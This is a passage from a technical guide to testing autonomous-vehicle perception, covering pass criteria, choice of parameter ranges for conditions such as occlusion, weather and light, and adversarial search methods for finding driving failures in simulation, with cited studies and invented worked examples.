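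The strict rule also leaves many collisions unexplained. When Wang and colleagues ran two earlier search tools on Pylot, 47 of 98 collisions from one tool and 190 of 265 from the other could not be attributed to a single module.

For the van scene, the half-second window is too short. Suppose the pedestrian becomes visible at 40 m but the software detects her only at 15 m. The car brakes but still hits her about 1.2 s later. Perception is correct for the last half second before the collision, so the tool would not attribute the collision to perception, even though the late detection was decisive. The window would have to reach back about three seconds, to when she came into view.

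The published error formula is also flawed. It multiplies the overlap for each detected object by a weight that falls from one at the car to zero at the edge of the sensor range, then subtracts the average from one. A single object at 60% of the range, detected with a perfect box, gets an error of 0.6. This is above the tool's threshold of 0.5, so unless the code differs from the formula, the tool counts perfect perception of distant traffic as an error.

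A simpler check works for a suite that targets perception. The tester reruns each collision with the true object list from the moment the pedestrian becomes visible. If the collision disappears, better perception would have prevented it. If it remains, either the car could not have avoided it or the fault lies downstream of perception. The stopping distance helps to distinguish these two cases.

### Testing perception alone or the whole vehicle

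Component tests score perception by itself, usually in open loop. They need few resources and show directly which part needs work. Schreier and colleagues found that their results can also predict driving performance. They trained eight lidar detector designs, saved each after 36 and 72 hours, and ran all 16 versions in the same driving system on 36 routes in CARLA. The strength of the correlation between the nuScenes detection score and the number of collisions was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Average precision with more weight on near objects had a stronger correlation, at 0.955. Computing the scores took about four minutes, while driving the routes with one detector took three days.

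This is good evidence for using component scores to compare detectors, but weaker evidence that a particular detector is good enough. The correlation comes from averages over all routes, so it does not show whether a detector will find a crouching child in fog in time. Including half-trained versions probably widened the range of detector quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Schreier and colleagues also computed the scores from data logged on the same drives, and warn that a different planner might depend on other features of the objects.

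The argument for whole-system tests is that safety is a property of the whole vehicle. Hoss and colleagues argue that perception can at best be reliable, because whether an error is dangerous depends on what the planner does with it. However, the tester has to repeat the runs for every new planner, since a late detection that was harmless with the old planner can lead to a collision if the new one passes parked vans faster.

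Some metrics are meant to combine the advantages of both. They measure how far the planner's plan based on the detected objects differs from its plan based on the true object list. Hoss and colleagues report that one such metric would have significantly changed the rankings in the nuScenes contest and agreed better with human judgements of which errors are dangerous. But in Schreier and colleagues' experiment, the better of two simple planner-based metrics had a correlation of 0.77 with collisions, compared with 0.90 for ordinary average precision. The two results concern different metrics and planners, so neither settles whether the approach works in general.

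Another compromise is to leave out the perception network. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes error models that stand in for both the sensors and the perception software. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the test program adds errors to the true positions and speeds from the simulator. Such tests show which errors the planner tolerates, but not how often a real network makes them.

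For the van scene, it makes sense to apply the time-to-detection rule to every run and reserve closed-loop tests for a smaller set. This set should include both passes and failures from the component test, because a detection within the time limit may still have the wrong speed or position.

### Signs of a bad criterion

A quick check is to plot the failures against the distance at which the object first becomes visible. If most failures at 50 km/h occur below 23 m and remain when the tester supplies the true object list, the criterion is measuring braking performance rather than perception.

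Another warning sign is a verdict that changes when a threshold changes slightly. The tester can check for this by recomputing the verdicts from stored logs, for example with a matching distance of 1 m instead of 2 m, without rerunning the simulator. The tester should also vary the assumptions behind a requirement. For example, reducing the assumed braking from 6 to 5 m/s² increases the required detection distance from 23 m to 26 m. If many verdicts change, the tester should report by how many metres or seconds each run passed or failed, since the number of failures depends mostly on the choice of threshold.

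Verdicts can also change when the tester repeats a run. To reduce this variation, Wang and colleagues used CARLA's synchronous mode, in which the simulator and the driving software advance in step. A driving system may still be sensitive to details that should not matter. Li and colleagues cite tests in which systems passed a scenario and then failed it after the testers rotated the whole layout on the map, with all relative distances and speeds unchanged.

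Replaying the same recorded sensor data helps locate the cause. If the detection times stay the same but the closed-loop verdicts vary, the variation comes from the simulator or the rest of the driving system. If the car hits the pedestrian in three of ten repetitions, the tester should record three failures out of ten, because a single run would have shown only a pass or a failure.

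## Choosing parameter ranges that reach known weaknesses

After setting the pass criterion, the tester has to decide how far to vary each parameter. Suppose the tester runs the van scene at four levels of occlusion, holds everything else constant and counts how often the software detects the pedestrian within the time limit. The numbers are again invented.

| Share of the pedestrian hidden | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
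|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 97% | 81% | 34% |

If straight lines join these points, the average detection rates for the three 25-point bands are 98%, 89% and 57.5%, each the mean of the band's two ends. A tester who spreads the runs evenly from 0 to 50% occlusion will therefore report a detection rate of (98 + 89)/2 = 93.5%, while one who continues to 75% will report (98 + 89 + 57.5)/3 = 81.5% for the same network. A network with a rate five points lower at every level would score 88.5% over the shorter range and appear to beat the better network tested over the longer range.

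Automated search doesn't remove this dependence, because a search that stops at 50% occlusion cannot find the misses at 75%, however thorough it is. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists the parameter ranges of its simulated sensor faults as a threat to its validity, although it argues that its search explores them thoroughly whatever their size.

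### Conditions that degrade perception

A tester needs a list of known weaknesses before setting parameter ranges to reach them. The list can draw on the developer's validation errors, incident reports, sensor physics and published robustness studies.

Validation errors are the most relevant because they come from the network under test. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts missed pedestrians by what hid them: an object in the scene, other pedestrians, or both. If objects account for most of the misses, the tester has a reason to vary how much of the pedestrian the van hides. Incident reports add situations where perception errors have already caused harm. *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites an Uber accident as an example of a situation that can look harmless when a test uses the true positions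 of all objects but dangerous when it includes sensor errors.

In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians in KITTI, a public dataset of German street scenes, and 3% of the visible ones. Distance may explain some of the gap, since the hidden pedestrians were 16.9 m away on average and the visible ones 13.2 m. The detections at 5 to 10 m include only ten different heavily hidden pedestrians, so a simulator is useful for adding cases at that range.

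Which part of the body is hidden also matters. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons, another set of street images. Hiding any joint, from the ankles up, significantly raised the miss rate. The detectors also missed more people seen from the side, as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van would be. People were harder to detect when they stood with their legs together, as many do while waiting at a crossing, or had straight arms. Straight elbows were three times as common in the data as bent ones, so a tester who looked only for rare postures would have overlooked the weakness with straight arms.

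*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) reports radar and lidar measurements of an adult dummy in an indoor weather hall, at eight distances from 3 to 44 m. The tests used rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour and fog with a visibility of 20 and 6 m. In the paper's model, fog weakens the lidar signal far more than the radar signal, while rain affects the radar slightly more. The standard formula for lidar in fog needed a correction factor of 0.199 to fit the measurements, so the real loss of signal in this hall was about a fifth of what the formula predicts. A tester who relied on the formula alone might rule out distances at which the lidar still works. The measurements include no fog with visibility above 20 m, so they don't show the effect of lighter fog.

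*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American standards institute NIST, tested five camera detectors in the CARLA simulator as a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. The first sweep combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion, giving 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). Fog and low sun harmed detection most. Another 1,056 scenarios widened the weather ranges to the simulator's limits and added trees, bushes and altered signs. A run was safe if the detectors' average confidence in the sign reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m, and did not fall below that level afterwards.

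The table shows eight runs that the study describes in detail.

| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reaches 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hides the sign | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
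| Low sun, maximum cloud and rain, 57% fog, tree partly hides the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun 10° below the horizon | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, 71% fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues emphasize how weather and occlusion compound each other. But in these runs, the ambulance causes most of the delay by itself, and bad weather adds only a metre or two. When the tree is the obstruction, the detectors almost reach the threshold in time, even in much worse weather. For the altered sign, fog makes a large difference at the stopping distance. These are selected cases, and the study gives no overall failure rate, so they show what can happen but not how often.

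Vassilev and colleagues also set too easy a target for the rainy runs by using the dry-road stopping distance throughout, although their own formula gives 50.72 m on wet asphalt. They report no confidence values beyond 43.55 m in their simulated case studies.

A weakness for one kind of object may not exist for another. Low light makes pedestrians in dark clothes harder to detect, but traffic signs reflect headlights back to the car and can stand out better at night. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this explanation for its results on 221,068 recorded sequences, in which its system missed 0.49% of signs. It treats its night miss rate as a lower bound, because the people who checked the recordings also found distant signs harder to see in the dark. The miss rate was 0.66% on rural roads and 1.16% on highways, where the system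 must recognise signs from further away and at higher speed. A simulator that leaves out the reflection would make signs look harder to detect at night than they are.

### What disagreement between networks shows

Vassilev and colleagues also measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the five detectors' confidence scores. The detectors form a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. If one network detects a sign with near-certain confidence and another finds none, one of them is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing whether there is a sign. Disagreement is therefore useful for picking out difficult images in unlabelled road recordings. In a simulator, the tester knows where the sign is and can count misses directly, but disagreement can still show which part of a range is worth more runs.

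Disagreement can be low even when all the networks are wrong. In one of the study's two real-road tests, a car approached a stop sign at 25 mph while a person partly blocked the view. All five detectors had a confidence of about zero from 39 m down to the stopping distance of 19 m, so disagreement was also close to zero. Average confidence did not pass 0.75 until just before 13 m. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat low disagreement combined with low confidence as a warning of systemic failure.

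Part of that agreement comes from the method, which sets any confidence below 0.20 to zero, so detectors at 0.02 and 0.19 count as identical. All five detectors were also trained on the same photograph collection, COCO, so they may share weaknesses. The average can also mislead in the other direction. If four detectors find the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the run fails.

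### Turning a weakness into a parameter

"Poor visibility" is too vague to test, so the tester needs a quantity that the simulator can vary and that can also be measured in real images for comparison. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) uses average brightness and the share of dark pixels for night, a sharpness score for motion blur, and the share of very bright pixels together with contrast for glare. For small or distant pedestrians, it uses the height of the box around the person in the image. A crouching person 0.9 m tall at 25 m has the same box height as a 1.8 m adult at 50 m, so this one measure covers both cases.

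Some of his measures are only approximate. He detects occlusion by checking whether a person's bounding box is close to a vehicle's or overlaps it, which also flags someone standing in full view in front of a car. He measures crowding by counting the people detected, so the count falls when the detector misses people. In a simulator, the tester can calculate both from the true positions.

Occlusion usually results from other settings, such as where the van stands, how high the camera is and how fast the pedestrian walks. The tester therefore varies the positions, calculates the occlusion in each run and then sorts the runs into occlusion bands. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) similarly treats occlusion as calculated from the scene, and lists sensor properties separately because they belong to the vehicle under test, not the street.

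Weather needs several parameters. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) presents a causal model, based on experts' answers, of why lidar misses objects. In the model, weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections, and these can lead to misses. A single "rain" setting doesn't show which of these steps caused a miss. A fog density of 67% in CARLA is a software setting, so the tester also has to find out what visibility in metres it corresponds to before comparing it with the ODD or with Weihmayr and colleagues' measurements.

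A perception error can hurt someone only in a dangerous traffic situation. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2021), a review of 86 papers, gives the example of sudden glare that makes the software miss the car ahead in one frame. Object tracking will very likely make up for the missed detection, but it may not if the glare lasts longer and the car ahead is close. The tester should therefore vary distance or speed along with every condition that affects the sensors.

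### Limits from sensor physics

For radar, an equation can give a first estimate of the range. Elster, Linnhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Design Criteria for Logical Scenarios*, calculate the greatest distance r at which a radar can detect a pedestrian:

r⁴ = σ · G₁ · G₂ · λ² · P · 10^(−2κr) / ((4π)³ · P_min)

Here σ is how strongly the pedestrian reflects radar waves, G₁ and G₂ describe how well the antennas send and receive in her direction, λ is the wavelength, P is the transmitted power and P_min is the weakest signal the radar can distinguish from noise. The term with κ accounts for signal loss in rain. Because r appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. Without rain, r is proportional to the fourth root of σ, so a person who reflects a tenth as much is detectable only up to 56% of the distance.

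Elster and colleagues applied this to a pedestrian at a crosswalk and a car that brakes based on radar data. They assumed the highest reflectivity in the literature for a pedestrian and added a safety margin so that the calculated area would not be too small. The car starts with the pedestrian at the edge of this area, and she begins to walk only when she is inside it. This avoids simulating long stretches in which the radar has nothing to detect.

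The method leaves about 1.4 million combinations to test from five parameters alone. Rain varies from 0 to 100 mm per hour in steps of 5, car speed goes up to 14 m/s in steps of 0.5, and pedestrian speed goes up to 4 m/s in steps of 0.2. The width of the road varies in 9 steps, and the pedestrian's position along it varies in 13.

Elster and colleagues exclude objects outside the area because tests of them are bound to fail. This makes sense for a pedestrian 200 m away but is dangerous close to the car. Suppose heavy rain cuts the radar's reach to 25 m, while the car needs 31 m to stop on a wet road. The tester would then exclude scenarios in which a pedestrian first appears at 35 m, although the car could stop for her if it detected her at once. The tester should compare the calculated reach with the stopping distance before excluding anything. If the reach is shorter, the developer has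 found a design problem without running a test.

### The pilot sweep

Next, a small pilot run shows where performance falls. The six parameters of the van scene have 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 levels, which gives 1,296 combinations. Changing one parameter at a time from an easy baseline takes 15 settings (1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3).

Each setting needs enough runs, and the runs must differ in details that the setting does not fix, such as the pedestrian's clothes or the exact position of the van. With 20 runs, a measured detection rate of 81% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the tester could not reliably distinguish it from 97%. With 100 runs, the margin is about 8 points.

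The tester then adds levels where neighbouring results differ most. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) uses this approach for vehicle control. It first tests the ends of each range. Wherever one level passes and the next fails, it tests values in between until the passing and failing levels are adjacent. It scores separately how much of each range the tests span and how much of the boundary between passing and failing they have found, as a suite can span most of a range and still miss much of the boundary.

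*DynLimit* (2026), another study of vehicle control, narrowed one such boundary to between 0.85 and 0.90 on its difficulty scale. It notes that smaller steps still do not locate a continuous boundary. In perception, the detection rate usually falls gradually, so the tester must choose an acceptable rate to define the boundary. If the tester requires a 90% detection rate in the van scene, linear interpolation between the results at 25% and 50% occlusion puts the boundary at about 36% occlusion.

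The detection rate falls most steeply, however, between 50 and 75%, so the next level to test is 62.5%. The straight line between those two levels gives a detection rate of 57.5% there. The average over the whole range would rise from 81.5% to 84.4% if the measured rate were 75%, and fall to 78.6% if it were 40%.

The suite needs easy and intermediate levels as well as the hardest cases, because a perception network that passes a hard case may still fail an easier one. Li and colleagues show that if an autopilot behaves consistently, in a sense they define, passing a maximally difficult case implies passing all the easier versions of it, but their cases vary only the distances and speeds of vehicles. In Vassilev and colleagues' run with the altered sign and the sun below the horizon, a perception network's average confidence fell from 0.82 at 19.55 m to 0.40 at 16.55 m, even though the car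 had come closer.

### Setting and recording the range

A useful range includes conditions in which the system passes reliably, conditions in which its performance declines, and conditions in which it often fails. The easy conditions help testers check the test itself, because a network that misses a fully visible adult at noon may be reacting to an unrealistic simulated body. Frequent failures under the hardest conditions show that the range extends past the region where performance declines.

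The ODD sets the outer limit of the parameter ranges. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that these ranges also help determine which scenarios are reasonably foreseeable. If the developer excludes snow, a failure in snow does not count against the car's performance inside the ODD. At 50 km/h the car takes 23 m to stop on a dry road, so in fog with 20 m visibility its cameras cannot show a pedestrian early enough for it to stop, however good the network is. The car has to slow down, use another sensor or stay off the road. If the ODD permits such fog at that speed, the tester should report the contradiction.

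Before the main run, the tester writes down the ranges and the reasons for them. The record for four parameters of the van scene might look like this.

| Parameter | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0–75% | The pilot detection rate falls from 99% to 34%. The steepest fall is above 50%, so half of the runs go there. |
| Distance at first visibility | 10–50 m | The range includes the stopping distance at 50 km/h on a dry road (23 m) and a wet one (31 m). |
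| Light | Day to unlit night | The ODD includes unlit streets. |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog | The heaviest rain (in mm per hour) and thickest fog (in metres of visibility) are the limits of the ODD. |

Sampling more densely near the boundary changes the overall detection rate. If the pedestrian is 50–75% occluded in half of the runs and each of the other bands gets a quarter, the software will detect the pedestrian in 75.5% of all runs, compared with 81.5% under even sampling. The tester should therefore report each band separately. The results for each band still do not show how often pedestrians are occluded to that degree on real roads.

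### When the range is wrong

If a parameter range is too narrow, the system passes at every setting. With occlusion limited to 25%, the network in the example would detect the pedestrian in 98% of runs, and the report would not show that detection falls at higher occlusion. If the network performs about as well at the hardest level as at the easiest, the tester should extend the range until performance drops or the range reaches the limit of the ODD.

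A range that is too wide fills the results with failures unrelated to perception. At 100% occlusion, for example, there is nothing left to detect. Assuming that the detection rate falls in a straight line from 34% to zero, extending the range to 100% lowers the average to 65.4%, but the developer learns little from the added band. Some ranges also allow failures before the test has properly begun. *LeGEND* (2024), which uses a language model to write scenarios, gives the example of two cars in the same lane with starting positions of 0–5 m and 5–10 m. Because cars have length, the two can overlap at the start. Many failures in the first moments of a run suggest this fault, as do failures that remain when the planner receives the true object list.

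Sometimes no parameter represents the weakness. Real cameras blur the image at higher speeds, but Vassilev and colleagues note that CARLA's images stay comparatively sharp. Raising the car's speed in such a simulator will not reveal a network's trouble with blur. In the van scene, the percentage of the body hidden does not distinguish a pedestrian whose legs are hidden from one who is visible only on her left side. The tester can check for missing parameters by recreating known misses from road data in simulation. If the network reliably detects a pedestrian it missed on the road, even though the parameter values are the same, either the list omits something important or the simulator does not reproduce it.

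One-at-a-time sweeps also miss weaknesses that appear only in combination. Suppose the software detects 97% of pedestrians at dusk and 96% of those in low-contrast clothing, but only 60% when both apply. A pilot that returns to the baseline after every change will miss this drop because it never tests the two conditions together. Six parameters form 15 pairs, so the tester can set both members of each pair to their hardest level by adding 15 settings. This still misses problems that need three extreme values at once. Vassilev and colleagues tested every combination, but this required so many runs that they could not add more factors or use finer steps.

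Ranges copied from an earlier study may not suit the car being tested. *Systematic Analysis of the Sensor Coverage of Automated Vehicles* argues that testers must select scenarios for each system, because every manufacturer uses its own set of sensors. For a shuttle that travels at 30 km/h and needs 10 m to stop, testers might use distances of 5 to 20 m. At 50 km/h, braking could not prevent a collision at any distance in that range. *LeGEND* takes its default ranges from earlier literature and map documentation and describes them as often conservative. Such values are acceptable as a starting point for a pilot, but if the only recorded reason for a range is "as in previous work", the testers probably did not run a pilot.

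The most tempting mistake is to adjust the range after seeing the main results. A developer who ran the van scene up to 75% occlusion and got 81.5% could decide that occlusion above 50% is unrealistic and report 93.5%. A range that ends just before a steep fall in performance should make a reader suspicious, especially if it differs from the one recorded beforehand. The developer may respond to a bad result by narrowing the ODD, for example by keeping the car off the road in thick fog, but cannot exclude occlusion this way, because any car on a city street will meet pedestrians who are partly hidden. If the tester finds an error in the range, the report should include both results and the reason for the change.

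### Is it circular to test for known weaknesses?

A possible objection is that these tests only confirm what the developer already knows, because the tester looks up where the network fails, sets the range to include those conditions, and then finds failures there.

Testing for a known weakness is not circular, because the result can turn out either way. A developer who knows that occlusion hurts detection may still not know whether performance collapses at 40% or 70% occlusion, or whether it collapses earlier at dusk. Retraining on more images of partly hidden people may also remove the weakness. The network might then detect 85% of pedestrians at 75% occlusion instead of 34%, and only a test that includes this level can show the improvement.

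The objection holds for weaknesses that nobody suspects. If the network fails to recognise people carrying large umbrellas and the suite contains no umbrellas, the tests will not reveal the failure, even with better ranges for light and occlusion. The developer's list of validation errors will also miss it if the perception software labelled the data. A developer who has tested every known weakness therefore cannot claim that the network has no others.

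Testers can find some weaknesses that are not yet on the list of known ones by using part of the test budget for other scenarios. They can vary properties that seem harmless, like the position of a pedestrian's arms, and have people check a random sample of recordings for objects that the software missed. When a check reveals an unexpected miss, testers add it to the list and give it its own parameter range in the next version of the suite.

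## Stress tests: searching for failures

The pilot sweep of the van scene will miss a weakness that appears only when three values are unusual at once, and running all 1,296 cells is a slow way to find it. Adversarial search can find it in fewer runs because it concentrates on the areas where earlier runs came closest to failing.

### The search loop

The tester first fixes the parameter ranges, the pass criterion and a budget, for example 300 simulations. The search then works as follows.

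1. Run a first set of scenarios spread across the ranges.
2. Score each run by how close it came to failure.
3. Create new scenarios near the ones with the worst scores, then run and score them.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out, and keep a record of every failure.

A pass or fail verdict is too coarse for step 2, because if the first 20 runs all pass, their verdicts don't show where to search next. Search programs therefore use a score called robustness, the margin by which a run meets or breaks a requirement. It is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. A car that must stay below 50 km/h and reaches 44 has a robustness of 6, and one that reaches 53 has a robustness of −3.

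Tuncali and colleagues score longer rules by combining the scores of their parts. The score for "always" is the lowest margin at any moment of the run. The score for "and" is the lower of two margins, the score for "or" is the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. In one example, a car following another must always stay behind it after the fifth second. The score is −1.08 because at the worst moment, a quarter of a second into that period, the following car's position is 1.08 m ahead of the other's.

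If a rule uses "and" to combine a margin in seconds with one in metres, the score is the smaller number, which is nearly always the one in seconds, so the tester should first put both on a common scale. A yes-or-no quantity such as "detected" is also a poor guide for the search because it has the same value for a near miss as for a case that isn't close. The time or distance of the detection works better.

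For the van scene, a suitable score is

robustness = distance to the pedestrian at the first stable detection − stopping distance.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish searches for conditions that trigger errors, such as glare, from searches for traffic situations in which an error is dangerous. The example below is of the first kind, and all its numbers are invented. The car always travels at 50 km/h on a dry road, and the pedestrian always comes into view at 40 m. Only the light, the contrast of her clothing and her size vary. The stopping distance is 23 m, so a detection at 30 m scores +7.

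| Round | Scenario | Light | Contrast | Pedestrian | Stable detection at | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Day | High | Adult | 38 m | +15 |
| 1 | B | Day | Low | Child | 34 m | +11 |
| 1 | C | Dusk | Medium | Crouching | 31 m | +8 |
| 1 | D | Lit night | Low | Adult | 29 m | +6 |
| 1 | E | Unlit night | High | Child | 27 m | +4 |
| 2 | F | Unlit night | Medium | Child | 24 m | +1 |
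| 2 | G | Unlit night | Low | Adult | 25 m | +2 |
| 2 | H | Lit night | Low | Child | 26 m | +3 |
| 2 | I | Unlit night | Low | Child | 16 m | −7 |

All five runs in the first round pass. D and E have the lowest scores, so the second round tests variations of them. F is E with less contrast, G is D without street lighting, and H is D with a child. Run I combines the light and the child from E with the clothing from D, and it fails. The software detects the child 7 m too late, and the car hits her at about 33 km/h. A third round would start from run I and vary the occlusion or the distance to find how far the failure region extends.

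The three parameters have only 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. If combination I is the only one that fails, nine different combinations picked at random have a 25% chance of including it. With so few, the tester could run them all. Search becomes worthwhile when there are many more combinations, or when parameters such as walking speed can take any value in a range.

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Tuncali and colleagues point out that, in general, no algorithm can prove that the score stays positive over the whole parameter space, so they look for counterexamples.

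### Which search method to use

The main methods differ in how they create the next scenarios.

| Method | How it creates new scenarios | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification by optimisation | Moves through the ranges towards lower scores | A precise requirement and mostly continuous parameters | Can settle on one local low point |
| Evolutionary search | Combines and alters the worst scenarios so far | A moderate number of parameters, including categories | Assumes that two bad scenarios combine into a worse one |
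| Adaptive stress testing | Chooses a disturbance at every time step and prefers likely ones | Failures that build up over a sequence of events | Needs a believable probability for each disturbance |
| Perception-guided fuzzing | Alters a scene and keeps it if perception does worse | A developer who can read the perception output | Many of the errors found may be harmless |

Tuncali and colleagues used their falsification tool, Sim-ATAV, with the Webots simulator to test a simple driving system that relied on SqueezeDet, a small neural network for camera images. In the test scenario, a pedestrian walked out in front of a parked car. The tool varied the speeds of the self-driving car and the pedestrian, the model and colour of the parked car, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes. A first set of 195 tests covered every combination of values for any three of the four parameters that seemed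 most important for avoiding a collision, and for any two of the others.

For each requirement, the tool then ran up to 300 more simulations, starting from the tests that had only just passed. It used simulated annealing, an optimisation method that usually moves to a lower score but sometimes accepts a higher one so that it can escape a local minimum.

| Requirement | Failures in the first 195 tests | Further failures from the search |
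|---|---|---|
| The car hits nothing | 67 | 5 |
| The camera detects a visible object in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision shortly after a sensor error | 67 | 12 |

Most of the failures came from the initial spread of 195 tests, which took two hours and ten minutes. The search took about three and a half hours per requirement. This comparison is not quite fair, because the search started from scenarios that had passed, but the figures also don't show that the search did better than 300 random tests would have. In a second scenario, where another car ran a red light, the tool needed 58 simulations to find a collision that followed a sensor error.

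Optimisation works best when a small change to the scenario produces a small change in the score, but changing a colour or car model can change the score abruptly. In one scene, SqueezeDet detected a pedestrian in white trousers but missed the white car next to him. When Tuncali and colleagues swapped the car for another white model, the network detected the car but missed the pedestrian. Sim-ATAV therefore covers such categories in the initial spread and optimises mainly over continuous parameters.

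Evolutionary search handles categories more easily. It keeps a group of scenarios, crosses the worst of them and makes random changes, as the second round of the van example did. According to Li and colleagues, this kind of search suits a small set of parameters, such as starting positions. They add that the crossing step is only a heuristic. For example, low sun and a row of trees may each make a pedestrian harder to detect, but when the two are combined, the trees may block the sun.

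When the test has to choose what everyone does at every moment, the number of parameters becomes too large, and Li and colleagues note that researchers then turn to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices lead to the result it is rewarded for. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, commonly uses it. At each time step t, the program picks a disturbance xₜ, such as a change in the pedestrian's pace or an error in a sensor reading. The tester supplies a probability for each disturbance. Among all sequences that end in a failure, the program looks for the one with the highest value of

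log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T).

This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the result is the most likely path to failure. Sequences without a failure receive a penalty, which is smaller if the car came close to a failure.

Suppose a collision can follow either from one sudden leap by the pedestrian, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or from three slight hesitations in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5. The three hesitations have a combined probability of 1 in 125, so adaptive stress testing ranks that path higher. A search that scored only the distance between car and pedestrian would rank both paths equally. The probability of the most likely path can understate the system's failure rate, because many other paths may also lead to a collision.

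### Guiding the search by perception errors

Fuzzing means giving a program many altered inputs to see which make it misbehave. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied it to the perception software of Baidu's Apollo 7.0, released in December 2021. Their tool, SimsV, started with ten scenes in the LGSVL simulator, each with one random object near the car. It then added, removed or swapped objects, moved them by a metre, turned them by 90° or changed their speed. After a five-second run, it kept the new scene if the guidance score had improved.

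They compared two guidance scores. The first was the average number of objects that Apollo failed to detect. The second was the number of neurons, the network's small computing units, that the new scene activated and the old one had not. The second score is based on the idea that activating new parts of the network may reveal new behaviour.

Pham and colleagues ran 300 rounds in each of four set-ups. With camera and lidar combined and the neuron score as a guide, the median recall was 0.6, so in half of the rounds Apollo missed at least four in ten objects on average. The paper gives six in ten instead of four, which does not follow from the median. In the median round, Apollo detected a car in 80% of the frames and a pedestrian in only 30%.

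They then let some of the riskiest runs continue for up to 45 seconds. They describe eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four runs that ended in the wrong place, which add up to 13, but they give the total as 11. In one collision, Apollo detected the pedestrian in only 45% of the frames during the four seconds before the crash, and reliably only in the last half second. In another, it hit a deer that it had not detected at any point during the turn.

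This two-stage approach saves time because short runs are enough to find perception errors, and only the suspicious scenes need long runs. However, Pham and colleagues compared the two scores only with each other, not with random changes, so their results don't show how much the guidance helped. The 2025 comparison of MoDitector with three other tools is better evidence that guiding the search by perception errors helps.

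### Errors that disturb the planner most

A search can also change the object list directly, without changing the scene. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for errors that make the car crash even though perception gets an excellent score. They used two planners in five CARLA scenarios, including overtaking a stationary car and turning left across oncoming traffic.

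The method first removes one vehicle from the object list for the entire drive and checks whether this causes a collision. If it does, the method shortens the period in which the vehicle is missing, step by step, to find roughly the shortest one that still causes a crash. It then puts some of the missing detections back with small errors in position or direction. It keeps a change only if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

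In the left turn, the shortest gap contained 48 missed detections and 330 correct ones. By the end of the search, one missed detection remained against 389 correct ones, the average position error was 6 cm, and the nuScenes detection score was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the errors found this way scored better than a real detector, BEVFusion, did on 99% of the nuScenes scenes where Sadeghi and colleagues had measured it. In the simplest scenario, following another car in its lane, the search needed much larger errors and reached a score of only 0.81.

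The average of 6 cm is misleading because the errors are concentrated in the moments when the two cars are close, and frame scores give those moments no extra weight. Schreier and colleagues found a strong correlation between detection scores and collisions. The two results are compatible because Schreier and colleagues measured typical errors, while Sadeghi and colleagues deliberately looked for exceptions.

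The evidence on whether a real detector would make these errors is mixed. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had drawn 100 random samples per scenario from a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors and adjusted the driving system until none caused a collision. Under the same model, the harmful errors found by the search were fairly likely. But small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash, so each harmful pattern occupies only a tiny region among all possible errors. Each region therefore has a low probability, even if the patterns inside it are individually plausible. There may be many such regions, and Sadeghi and colleagues say that nobody can compute their total probability.

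The experiment is also limited because it involved only cars, the tracker received their true speeds, and the other cars followed fixed paths whatever the tested car did. It is mainly useful for showing which errors the planner handles badly. In the van scene, for example, the tester could remove the pedestrian from the object list for shorter and shorter periods to find the longest gap the planner can tolerate at a given distance.

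### Keeping the search realistic

A search with no limits will soon produce implausible scenarios, such as a rubbish bin in the middle of the road. The car may well fail in them, but the developer learns little from those failures. One solution is to restrict the search to scenarios that could plausibly occur.

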